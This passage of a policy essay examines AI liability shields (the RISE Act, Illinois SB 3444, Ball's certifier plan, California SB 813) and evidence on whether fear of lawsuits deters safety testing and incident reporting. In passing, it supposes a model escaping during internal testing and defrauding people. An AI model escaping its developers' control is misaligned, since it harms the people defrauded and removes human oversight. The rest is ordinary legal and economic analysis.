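Senator Lummis's office denied in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill creates blanket immunity. It argued that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that professionals should verify an AI system's output and stand behind their advice. If a doctor relied on a model that overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, the patient would sue the doctor. The patient could recover damages if the doctor was careless, but might recover nothing from anyone if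 the doctor checked the output as well as any good doctor could.

Some of the bill's conditions are fairly demanding. The developer must publish its model specification, including hidden instructions to the model and guidance for the people who rate the model's answers in training. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new kind of failure, although it loses the immunity only if the missing update causes the harm.

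The standard for testing is looser. A developer's model card, which describes its tests and safeguards, must be at least as rigorous as those of its industry peers, so a bad model card may meet the standard if every developer tests badly.

The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill was introduced.

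### Illinois's bill on catastrophic harm

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill with a much broader immunity in February 2026. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect the developer of any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. The immunity would cover only "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

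The developer would not be liable for such a harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release.

Under these thresholds, if a model acting on its own seriously injured 99 people, they could sue for ordinary negligence, but if it injured 100, they would have to prove recklessness or intent. The developer would therefore have an interest in showing that more people were injured. There is a case for protecting developers from the largest claims, since insurers may refuse to cover them, as Schwarcz and Wolff expect. But those claims would arise from the harms that frontier safety filings exist to prevent.

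The publication condition is easy to meet. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and the bill sets no minimum for any of them. A developer must state whether it will use outside assessors, but apparently it may choose not to use them. It may redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining why. The bill forbids false statements only in a certificate about an agreement with a federal agency, although a lie in the protocol or transparency report could still help prove recklessness.

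A developer could also qualify in other ways:

- It could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.
- If it had a similar protocol, it could agree to follow the European Union's code of practice, or let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agency would not have to be satisfied with the results.
- It could comply with another state's substantially similar framework.

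The first of these resembles the FDA's clearance of devices similar to older ones, which did not block lawsuits in *Lohr*. The last might give developers immunity in Illinois for filings that California already requires them to publish. If so, Illinois would get no extra safety work in return.

The state senate never voted on the bill. After several deadline extensions, the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record. In July Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires outside safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

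### OpenAI's position

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April, according to a Wired report summarised in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Less than two months later, the company wrote in its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and not offer "blanket safe harbors".

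The two positions are hard to reconcile, since SB 3444 would have removed liability for negligence in the most severe cases. OpenAI could answer that the bill was not a blanket safe harbour because it excluded reckless developers and required developers to publish documents. The blueprint does not rule out that answer. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls the sentence "a stance rather than a standard". Khan points out that OpenAI does not specify what level of care developers owe, who could sue, or whether compliance with the federal rules would be a safe harbour or merely evidence of care.

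OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. Under *Riegel*, a jury's verdict can count as a state requirement, so a broadly worded override might block many injury claims without mentioning immunity. Congress could avoid this by expressly preserving those claims.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one. Those that met its standards and passed a yearly audit could not be sued in tort for harm that others caused by misusing their models.

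Ball accepts that tort law suits many of the harms people and businesses will cause with AI, but he objects to holding developers responsible for what their customers do. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball sees AI as a similar foundation for the rest of the economy. Tort liability depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, but almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable to a company that sells it. Ball compares the developer to someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and starts selling it. That person would soon stop if they were liable for everything the drinkers did.

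The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can often see how customers use it, whereas a telephone company does not decide which conversations to assist. Ball also notes that the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the analogy supports immunity only if the private bodies impose serious requirements.

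Ball's practical objections to lawsuits are stronger. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards for frontier AI, in whatever order cases reached them. Plaintiffs would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller firm that built a product on its model was more to blame. By Ball's account, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. But that programme pays victims from a fund, which Ball's plan lacks. Someone injured in an attack that a model helped a terrorist carry out could sue the terrorist, who probably could not pay.

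The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people. Developers would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights statutes. They would lose the protection if they were reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, or if the private body withdrew their certificate.

Competing certifiers might lower their standards to win customers. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Every developer the certifier had approved would then lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the government may hesitate to use a penalty that also falls on developers who did nothing wrong.

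### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California came close to adopting a version of this plan. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier under it, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the first draft.

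| Version | Effect on a lawsuit over an injury |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except to claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | None listed in the legislature's analysis |
| Signed, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

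The first draft was more generous than SB 3444 or Ball's plan because it protected even reckless companies. It also protected businesses that used a certified product. The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The analysis warned that such a business would be better off not looking for dangers, because no one could then show that it had caused harm on purpose. A certified developer would also have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required, which the analysis called a "check-the-box" approach.

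Supporters included academics and civil society experts, who argued that independent specialists could adapt standards faster than government agencies. Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company could already tell a jury it had followed a good private standard, so only companies whose certifier had set a bad standard needed immunity. The offer of immunity did not persuade the industry's lobbyists either. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and the trade group TechNet complained that industry would have too little influence over the certifiers.

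McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, and the Judiciary Committee then passed the bill by ten votes to none. The Appropriations Committee did not pass it until January 2026. By then, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet now objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives" for companies to take part.

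On 9 September the governor signed a much smaller law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until 2028 to decide how to designate auditors, and no developer has to hire one. A developer can tell a jury that it passed an audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. An injured person may also be able to tell the jury about an unfavourable audit.

### Whether the condition rewards safety work

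All these rules protect a company that has met some condition, but they differ in whether anybody examines its work before the harm occurs.

| Rule | What earns the protection | Who checks beforehand | What the protection leaves open | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Riegel* | Full approval of a device | The FDA | Claims that the company broke federal rules | Still law |
| Michigan's drug defence | Approval of a drug, and compliance with it | The FDA | Cases of bribery or fraud on the FDA | Repealed in 2023 |
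| RISE Act | Publishing documents and keeping them up to date | Nobody | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, and harm from a missed update | No action after introduction |
| SB 3444 | Publishing a protocol and a report, and following the protocol until release | Nobody | Intentional or reckless harm, and all smaller harms | Returned to committee |
| Ball's plan | Meeting a private body's standards | A licensed private body | Recklessness, gross negligence, deceit, and harm from the developer's own use | Not enacted in this form |
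| SB 813, first draft | Certification of the model | A designated private body | Intentional misconduct | Shield removed before passage |

The invented figures for the valve firm show why the check matters. If courts punish firms for failing to test, the firm expects to pay $8 million in damages if it never tests, so it prefers to test its valves and recall them for $7 million. Suppose instead that a law like SB 3444 covers the worker's injury, and the firm publishes a plan with a test too weak to find the fault. The firm follows its plan, finds nothing and keeps selling. It owes nothing unless the worker can prove that choosing such a weak test was reckless. The law would therefore reward the firm for the weaker plan, because finding the fault with a better one would have forced it to pay for the recall or risk losing its immunity by continuing to sell.

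An outside certifier could correct this by requiring a test that finds the fault. The firm would then have to recall the valves or risk a finding of recklessness. But certification is voluntary under Ball's plan, so the firm would join only if staying out cost more. If courts were lenient and an untested valve cost the firm only $3 million, the firm would stay out and never test. Immunity is attractive only when ordinary liability is a serious threat, so its advocates have a reason to preserve that liability.

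Supporters can reply that even a weak condition produces documents that outsiders can criticise. Under the RISE Act, for example, doctors would get information about a tool's failures that they might not get otherwise. This is a good argument for requiring publication, but a legislature can require it without taking away anyone's right to sue, as California did with SB 53.

A better argument is that even careful developers can fear a mistaken verdict. A developer that took reasonable care already has a defence to negligence, but it has to persuade a jury after a disaster, and the plaintiff may use the developer's own filing as evidence. Immunity would spare it that risk and much of the legal cost. It would also protect careless developers unless the condition for immunity excluded them, and requiring a published summary of the developer's own tests probably would not.

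### Narrower forms of protection

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in SB 813's second draft, would let a court hear evidence that a certified developer was careless. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an injured person could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption might have changed very little, because a negligence claim already requires proof of carelessness and a product liability claim often does not. The committee thought it might even lead to more lawsuits and more complicated ones. Legislators could strengthen the presumption by requiring clear and convincing evidence of carelessness to overcome it.

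Ball suggests a presumption as an alternative to full immunity but expects some developers would then decline to join. Another option in Ball's plan is to limit immunity to smaller harms, for example those with less than $500 million of property damage. For larger harms, the developer would get only a presumption or no protection. This is the reverse of SB 3444, and it seems better for frontier AI because developers would stay liable for the disasters that most worry the public. Ball acknowledges the practical drawback that somebody has to estimate the damage before anyone knows whether a lawsuit is allowed.

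A legislature could instead cap the damages. Victims would still recover some of their losses, and an insurer would know the most it might have to pay. A cap weakens deterrence only if it is lower than what victims could otherwise collect from the developer. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway, a cap near the value of its assets would change little, while a low cap would leave most of the loss with the victims.

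Taking immunity away from companies that lie is the easiest of these limits to defend, but it can fail in court, as Michigan's fraud exception largely did. SB 3444 could have had the same problem if a developer qualified for immunity by letting a federal agency evaluate its models and then deceived the agency. *Buckman* would be less of an obstacle for a state that relied on its own certifiers, because the ruling protects federal agencies. Congress could avoid the problem by stating in a federal immunity law that courts may decide for themselves whether the developer lied.

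## Does fear of liability reduce what firms investigate and disclose?

The disagreement over protecting safety filings is partly factual. People dispute whether exposure to lawsuits deters companies from looking for dangers and reporting them, whether legal protection brings out information that regulators can use, and whether frontier AI developers would behave like the railroads, hospitals and car makers that most of the evidence comes from. Deterrence comes first because a use bar or immunity can help only if fear of lawsuits is holding companies back.

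A company decides whether to look for a danger and then whether to disclose what it finds. A duty to file governs only the second decision, and in several economic models companies respond to that duty by not looking for dangers.

### Why looking can cost more than it saves

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified two opposite effects of monitoring employees for wrongdoing. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, which saves the company fines. But it also uncovers offences that happen anyway, and the government may obtain the evidence by subpoenaing the company's records or hearing from an employee.

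*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates the problem with a company with many employees. If the company does not monitor them, five commit an offence and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three commit an offence, but the government has a one in two chance of detecting each, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

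Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make every company pay for the harm its employees do, and to make it pay much more if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. Courts would need to know what good monitoring looks like, though Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified duty would lead companies to do some monitoring.

Their model is about deliberate misconduct. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, extend the idea to hazards that a company does not know it has. One of their cases is Coors, which reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violations to the state, which would never have known about them otherwise, and Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines based on that disclosure.

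Pfaff and Sanchirico find two reasons why companies in this position investigate too little. First, an investigation may find problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they do, and it makes the regulator more likely to discover them and fine the company. Second, a company that doesn't investigate is harder to catch, so on average it pays less than the harm it causes. They would remove both reasons by fining companies more if they have not investigated.

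A regulator usually can't see how hard a company looked for problems, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using indirect signs, such as how the regulator detected the violation. In their example, the regulator catches 30% of violators that have investigated, usually by finding a revealing document, and 15% of those that have not, usually without one. If the regulator charges eight times the harm when it finds no document and one and a third times the harm when it finds one, the average fine equals the harm for both kinds of company, counting violators that are never caught. (The article prints "one-third", but the figures only work with one and a third.) The company pays a lower fine when the regulator finds a damaging document, because the document shows that the company investigated, whereas a jury that reads such a document may well make the company pay more.

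*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that companies may avoid testing even when nobody can sue them. If the law makes a company publish what it learns, bad results will reduce its sales, so testing is worth less to it. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can keep bad results to itself. Customers will be suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it has bad results or no results. Companies therefore test more under voluntary disclosure but publish only the good results, so either rule could be better for the public.

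Adding negligence liability to this model changes nothing, because companies take the care the law requires and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes, customers know they will be compensated, so disclosure no longer affects sales. Polinsky and Shavell do not consider that a jury might award more because the company wrote something down. In their model, companies test less because they fear losing sales, so a use bar would not restore the lost testing. A government could avoid the problem by requiring the right tests, but regulators rarely know enough to choose them. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

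### A developer deciding whether to test

In the invented figures for the valve firm, a recall removed the danger completely. When a repair leaves some of the danger in place, as many do, a written finding creates much more legal risk for the company.

Suppose a frontier developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. If the developer leaves the flaw alone, it will cause $100 million of harm, and the developer will have to pay for it. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $1 million, and a fix costs $20 million. Even after the fix, there is a 30% chance that the harm occurs. If it does, the jury sees the written finding and awards four times as much, because the developer knew about the flaw.

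| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is usable in court | $1m + 10% × ($20m + 30% × $400m) = $15m | 10% × $100m = $10m |
| A use bar keeps the finding out | $1m + 10% × ($20m + 30% × $100m) = $6m | $10m |
| The finding is usable, and the developer pays $6m if it does not test | $15m | $10m + $6m = $16m |

The public would be better off if the developer tested. The test, the occasional fix and the remaining harm cost $6 million on average, compared with $10 million of harm without testing. But when the finding can be used in court, the developer saves $5 million by not testing. Either a bar on using the finding in court or a penalty of more than $5 million for not testing would make testing cheaper for the developer.

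The problem arises because the fix is imperfect. If it always worked, nobody would be hurt afterward, no jury would see the finding, and testing would cost the developer only $3 million. Fear of a written finding should therefore matter most where a company can reduce a danger but not remove it. That is probably true of much AI safety work. For instance, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training can weaken in long conversations.

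A use bar can work in this example even if it doesn't keep out all the evidence of what the developer knew. The developer will test as long as the finding multiplies the award by less than about 2.3. If the plaintiff could prove part of that knowledge through emails and testimony, and the award doubled instead of quadrupling, testing would cost $9 million, which is still less than the cost of not testing.

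A penalty for not testing doesn't take away any of the injured person's evidence, but it needs a regulator that can enforce it. If the regulator notices only one in five failures to test, the penalty has to exceed $25 million. The developer might also satisfy a badly written rule by running a cheap test that it expects to find nothing. Juries could impose the penalty themselves by awarding more than $150 million against a developer that never tested, since not testing would then cost more than $15 million on average.

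All of this depends on how much more a jury awards when the company has put the danger in writing.

### How juries treat companies that analyse risk

Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has long argued that American juries punish companies for studying safety. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015) describes a 1973 General Motors memo that valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000. On that basis, preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The memo was central to a later trial over severe burns suffered by six people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs claimed that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car.

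In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* connects the award partly to the memo. It also describes a similar case in which a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a child died in a minivan with an allegedly defective door latch. Chrysler had calculated that a new latch would cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling.

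These verdicts do not show that juries punish sound analysis, because the jurors may have been punishing a bad decision. By Viscusi's own calculation, GM had valued lives at about a thirty-fifth of the proper figure, and moving the tank would have brought safety benefits of $77 per car. Judges can also reduce the damages that juries award, as happened in the Ford Pinto case.

Viscusi therefore ran experiments that varied the analysis and held the accident constant. The first study had 489 participants and the second had 206, all eligible for jury service. In the first study's main scenarios, a car maker could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, but did not do so until after the accident. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and participants read standard legal instructions before deciding whether to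 add punitive damages and how much.

| What the company did before the accident | Participants who favoured punitive damages | Median punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $3 million, the road-safety regulator's figure at the time | No fewer | $10 million |
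| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company said it never used (second study) | 89% | $3 million |

Participants treated the company that followed the regulator's own method most harshly. Viscusi suggests that they took the $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send the company a message. If so, a developer that assigns a high dollar value to human life in its risk assessment might do worse in court than one that avoids numbers.

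Including the $800,000 in compensation, the typical total award is $1.8 million with no analysis and $4.3 million or $10.8 million with one. The award is therefore about 2.4 or 6 times as large with an analysis, and the fourfold increase assumed for the hypothetical developer is between those multiples. That developer would choose not to test at either multiple.

But the experiments measure something narrower than the effect of a safety filing. In every scenario the company left the danger in place until someone was hurt. None involved a company that tried and failed to fix a flaw it had found, which is the case that matters to the developer's decision. Jurors might be far more forgiving of that company. The participants were also reacting to a price on human life, and a report that 14 of 200 valves stuck contains no such price. And doing no analysis gave little protection, since 85% of participants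 wanted to punish the company that had done none.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the basic finding but questions Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. MacCoun points out that all the participants knew about the accident, so differences between the groups could not show this bias. Ordinary people may instead think it is wrong to trade lives against money. The reason matters less to a company deciding whether to write an analysis than the size of the award.

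MacCoun also warns that these simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. The participants decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias. But deliberation does not necessarily help the company. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book by Viscusi and four colleagues that reports about 20 experiments. One of its main findings is that punitive awards became larger and more variable when mock jurors deliberated.

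There is no clear evidence that a legislature could solve the problem by having judges instruct juries not to penalise careful analysis, or by letting judges set the awards. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) reports that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. But Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, rejects the case that Viscusi and a colleague made against juries in a related study. According to MacCoun, Lempert argues that judges and jurors showed roughly equal hindsight bias after accounting for differences in how the researchers tested them.

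Viscusi ran the second study himself, so it is not an independent replication. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a written cost-benefit analysis can make a jury angrier at a company that decided against a safety improvement, but they do not show whether companies respond by analysing less.

### The words General Motors told employees to avoid

The best-known evidence of a company controlling what its employees wrote about safety comes from General Motors. The ignition switches in several of its models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. An engineering manager wrote in 2005 that changing the switch would cost 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for machinery. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not notify NHTSA of the defect until February 2014, although it was legally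 required to do so within five days of determining that a defect affected safety. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch, but by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum, and attached some of the company's internal guidance to the settlement. In one memo, GM told employees to write only "engineering results, facts, and judgments" and listed words to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Titanic" and "you're toast", but the list also included "safety", "defect", "dangerous" and "problem". Another memo, on how employees who drove company cars should report faults, included "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" and "Dangerous ... almost caused accident" among its examples of unhelpful comments.

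Part of this advice is sensible, because an engineer learns more from a report that a switch slipped in 6 of 50 tests than from one that calls the car a deathtrap. But an employee who cannot write "safety" or "defect" will struggle to explain why a fault matters. GM officials classified the ignition switch as an issue of customer "convenience", and Viscusi thinks the restrictions on language may be one reason.

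The inquiry that GM commissioned also described a culture in which people avoided responsibility. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed that something should happen, but nobody intended to do it. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others. Viscusi notes that the inquiry's 315-page report mentions no systematic study of the costs and benefits of fixing a safety problem. GM had produced such studies in the 1970s, and plaintiffs later used them against it.

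Viscusi calls fear of litigation a "reasonable hypothesis" for this change but acknowledges that nobody knows whether it was the cause. The warning about "a lawsuit waiting to happen" suggests that someone at GM was thinking about courts. But GM had other reasons to choose its words carefully, which a use bar would not have removed. Calling a fault a safety defect could start the five-day deadline for telling NHTSA, and a recall would be expensive even if nobody sued.

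The case also shows that restricting the words employees use is a poor way to avoid liability. GM still paid the fine, set up a compensation fund and paid $900 million in a criminal case, and the list of forbidden words became evidence of its attitude to safety. A well-advised company might conclude that it should report dangers promptly, or that it should give such instructions orally rather than in writing.

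### Forecasts to investors

Securities law is another place to look for evidence that fear of liability reduces disclosure. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave public companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts. In private lawsuits, a company is generally not liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if it labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

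If fear of lawsuits had been keeping companies quiet, they should have published more forecasts after 1995. But the threat of a lawsuit can also push a company to disclose. Investors who buy shares while a company is hiding bad news can sue when the news comes out, and the longer the company waits, the more such investors there are. Weaker liability could therefore lead to more optimistic forecasts and slower announcements of bad news. A simple count of disclosures would mix the two effects.

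AI developers face the same conflict, with a reason to publish less about their models' dangers if they fear being sued over what they write, and a reason to publish more if they fear being sued for failing to warn. The effects of the safe harbour for forecasts are also weak evidence of whether a developer would run an expensive safety test that it could skip. A forecast is easier to produce, and a company has to estimate its profits anyway to run its business, so the safe harbour mainly affects whether it publishes the estimate.

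### What AI companies record instead of incidents

The most direct account of chilling in AI comes from Sean McGregor, who in 2018 began building the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that AI systems have caused. He hoped that companies and governments would collect their own records and share them, as the aviation industry does. McGregor (2026) reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, a June blog post, that after eight years this has largely not happened.

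McGregor blames product liability for much of the companies' reluctance. Plaintiffs suing for damages must show a harm, and an incident report gives them a written description of one, often with an explanation of its cause. McGregor thinks the risk is growing because courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

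According to McGregor, many companies still collect information, but under other names. They keep user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These serve some of the purposes of incident records without describing anything as a harm. If McGregor is right, fear of liability reduces what companies share more than what they know. A company's engineers may still learn that a model gives dangerous advice, but other companies do not, and a regulator that asks for "incidents" may receive very little.

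Calling an incident record a "bug report" would not by itself protect it from discovery. The main effect may be to make the record less useful to everyone, since a bug report does not have to include who was hurt or why.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could improve products, but people injured by them could end up with a list of design changes and no account of what prompted them. McGregor advises governments to start with reports of security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Security agencies already have systems for sharing information about software weaknesses, and companies are less likely to see such a report as an admission that their product hurt someone.

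McGregor has an unusually broad view of the field from talking to researchers and governments on six continents, but the post doesn't survey companies or compare those that face lawsuits with those that don't. The lack of sharing also has simpler explanations. Until recently no law required companies to share, a company that shared its failures would have helped its rivals, and there was no agreed definition of an AI incident.

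Fear of liability does not suppress all disclosure. OpenAI published the self-harm test result that the Raines now cite against it, although it could have left the result out. Checking whether developers publish fewer such results now that plaintiffs quote them would be a better test of McGregor's account.

### Fears that a use bar would not remove

A company may keep quiet for reasons other than fear of liability, and changing the rules of evidence would not remove those reasons.

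Frontier AI developers also have reason to withhold information that attackers or rivals could use. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack could help the next attacker, and a description of training methods could help a rival. A confidentiality rule addresses this concern, but a bar on using a public filing in court does not, because attackers and rivals can still read the filing.

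Fear of reputational harm has a similar effect. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies test less because they expect to lose customers if they have to publish bad results. The developer of a consumer chatbot might lose more from news coverage of a failed safety test than from any verdict. Keeping the filing confidential would ease that fear but would also deny customers the information they need to choose a safer product.

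Companies also fear regulators. The million dollars that Colorado wanted from Coors was a fine, so a rule limited to private lawsuits would not have helped the company. Such a rule also would not help a developer that expects the government to delay its model after a bad test result. To ease that fear, the law would have to limit regulators, as Congress did for cyber incident reports.

The engineer who first notices a flaw usually does not pay the damages, and is more likely to worry about annoying a manager, delaying a launch or losing a job. At GM, the instructions about language came from the employer, and a use bar would not have helped an employee who ignored them. Whistleblower protection, or a way to report directly to the regulator, would help such employees more. But the manager's reaction may itself come from the company's fear of lawsuits, so it is hard to separate that fear from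 the employees' own by asking them why they kept quiet.

If a law changes only the legal consequences of an investigation, and companies then investigate more, fear of the law was probably holding them back. Something close to this test occurred in the United States, where some states protected companies' environmental audits and others did not. Using data from 1989 to 2003, Guerrero and Innes found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

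## What happened when governments protected safety reports

Governments have protected safety reports in aviation, medicine, environmental law and cybersecurity. Protection often seems to bring in more reports, but its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Removing the fear of punishment or lawsuits does not by itself make anyone safer, because the extra reports may repeat what the regulator already knew or go unused.

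### Near misses in the air

A regulator may learn that two aircraft almost collided only if a pilot or controller reports it, because a near miss leaves no wreckage. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote American air safety rules, promised to keep the names of people who reported near misses confidential and not to use their reports to discipline anyone. FAA's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959) explains that this was not complete immunity, because the government could still punish a pilot using information from another source. The promise was in effect a use bar. The scheme ended in 1959, after the Board decided that more reports would only repeat what it had already learned.

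In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote that many near misses might still go unreported because people feared enforcement, and that the reports it did receive often lacked useful detail. The FAA therefore offered full immunity from 1 January 1968. If somebody reported a near miss, the agency would take no action against anyone involved, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. It would also keep the report from the public if the reporter asked in writing.

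The FAA planned to grant this immunity for one year. That December, it called the reporting "successful", without giving figures, and continued the immunity (FAA, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1968). It later extended the policy to the end of 1971 to measure whether the changes it had made since the study were working (FAA, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1969).

The FAA learned from the reports that most of the hazardous near misses in 1968 happened in crowded airspace near large airports, where planes under air traffic control mixed with planes whose pilots navigated by sight. But the National Transportation Safety Board studied the 38 collisions that year and found that most had happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. A regulator that relied only on the near-miss reports would have looked for collisions in the wrong places. Get the Flick's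 *FAA History Lesson* (2007), which reprints the FAA's official chronology, gives both findings.

The immunity ended on 31 December 1971. The FAA said it no longer needed the policy because later reports had confirmed the findings of its study. It kept asking for reports, and promised in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) to respond with corrective action that was "positive rather than disciplinary".

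*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that the number of reports filed "fell dramatically" in 1972, once the immunity had ended, and that the FAA abandoned the programme because it was receiving so little useful information. This looks like good evidence that losing immunity discouraged reporting, since the protection changed while the job of flying stayed much the same. But Eisenbraun gives no figures and relies on testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing, at which aviation groups were defending a later form of immunity. Eisenbraun also writes that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, whereas the FAA's own circulars show that it lasted four years.

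The surviving numbers do not show whether the immunity changed how many near misses were reported. By early 1970 people were reporting an estimated 2,000 or more a year, but the FAA's circulars give no annual counts from before or after the immunity for comparison. A federal table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, begins in 1980, with 568 reports. By then pilots could also report to NASA.

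The FAA's count of near misses was also unreliable. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group found near-miss reports in the FAA's regional offices that had never reached its database. The FAA then raised its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Since it had missed nearly half the reports for 1984, it could have missed many in 1972 too.

### Why pilots trusted NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines crew had a similar incident about six weeks earlier, but the information stayed inside United.

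The FAA responded in May 1975 with a new reporting programme that covered hazards of every kind, not just near misses. It again offered immunity from discipline, except in cases involving accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Most pilots and controllers did not use the programme. Many believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in its earlier near-miss study, and the Air Line Pilots Association wanted a third party to handle the reports.

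In April 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting safety reports to NASA, which doesn't license pilots or regulate airlines. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Eisenbraun cites testimony that reports increased about tenfold.

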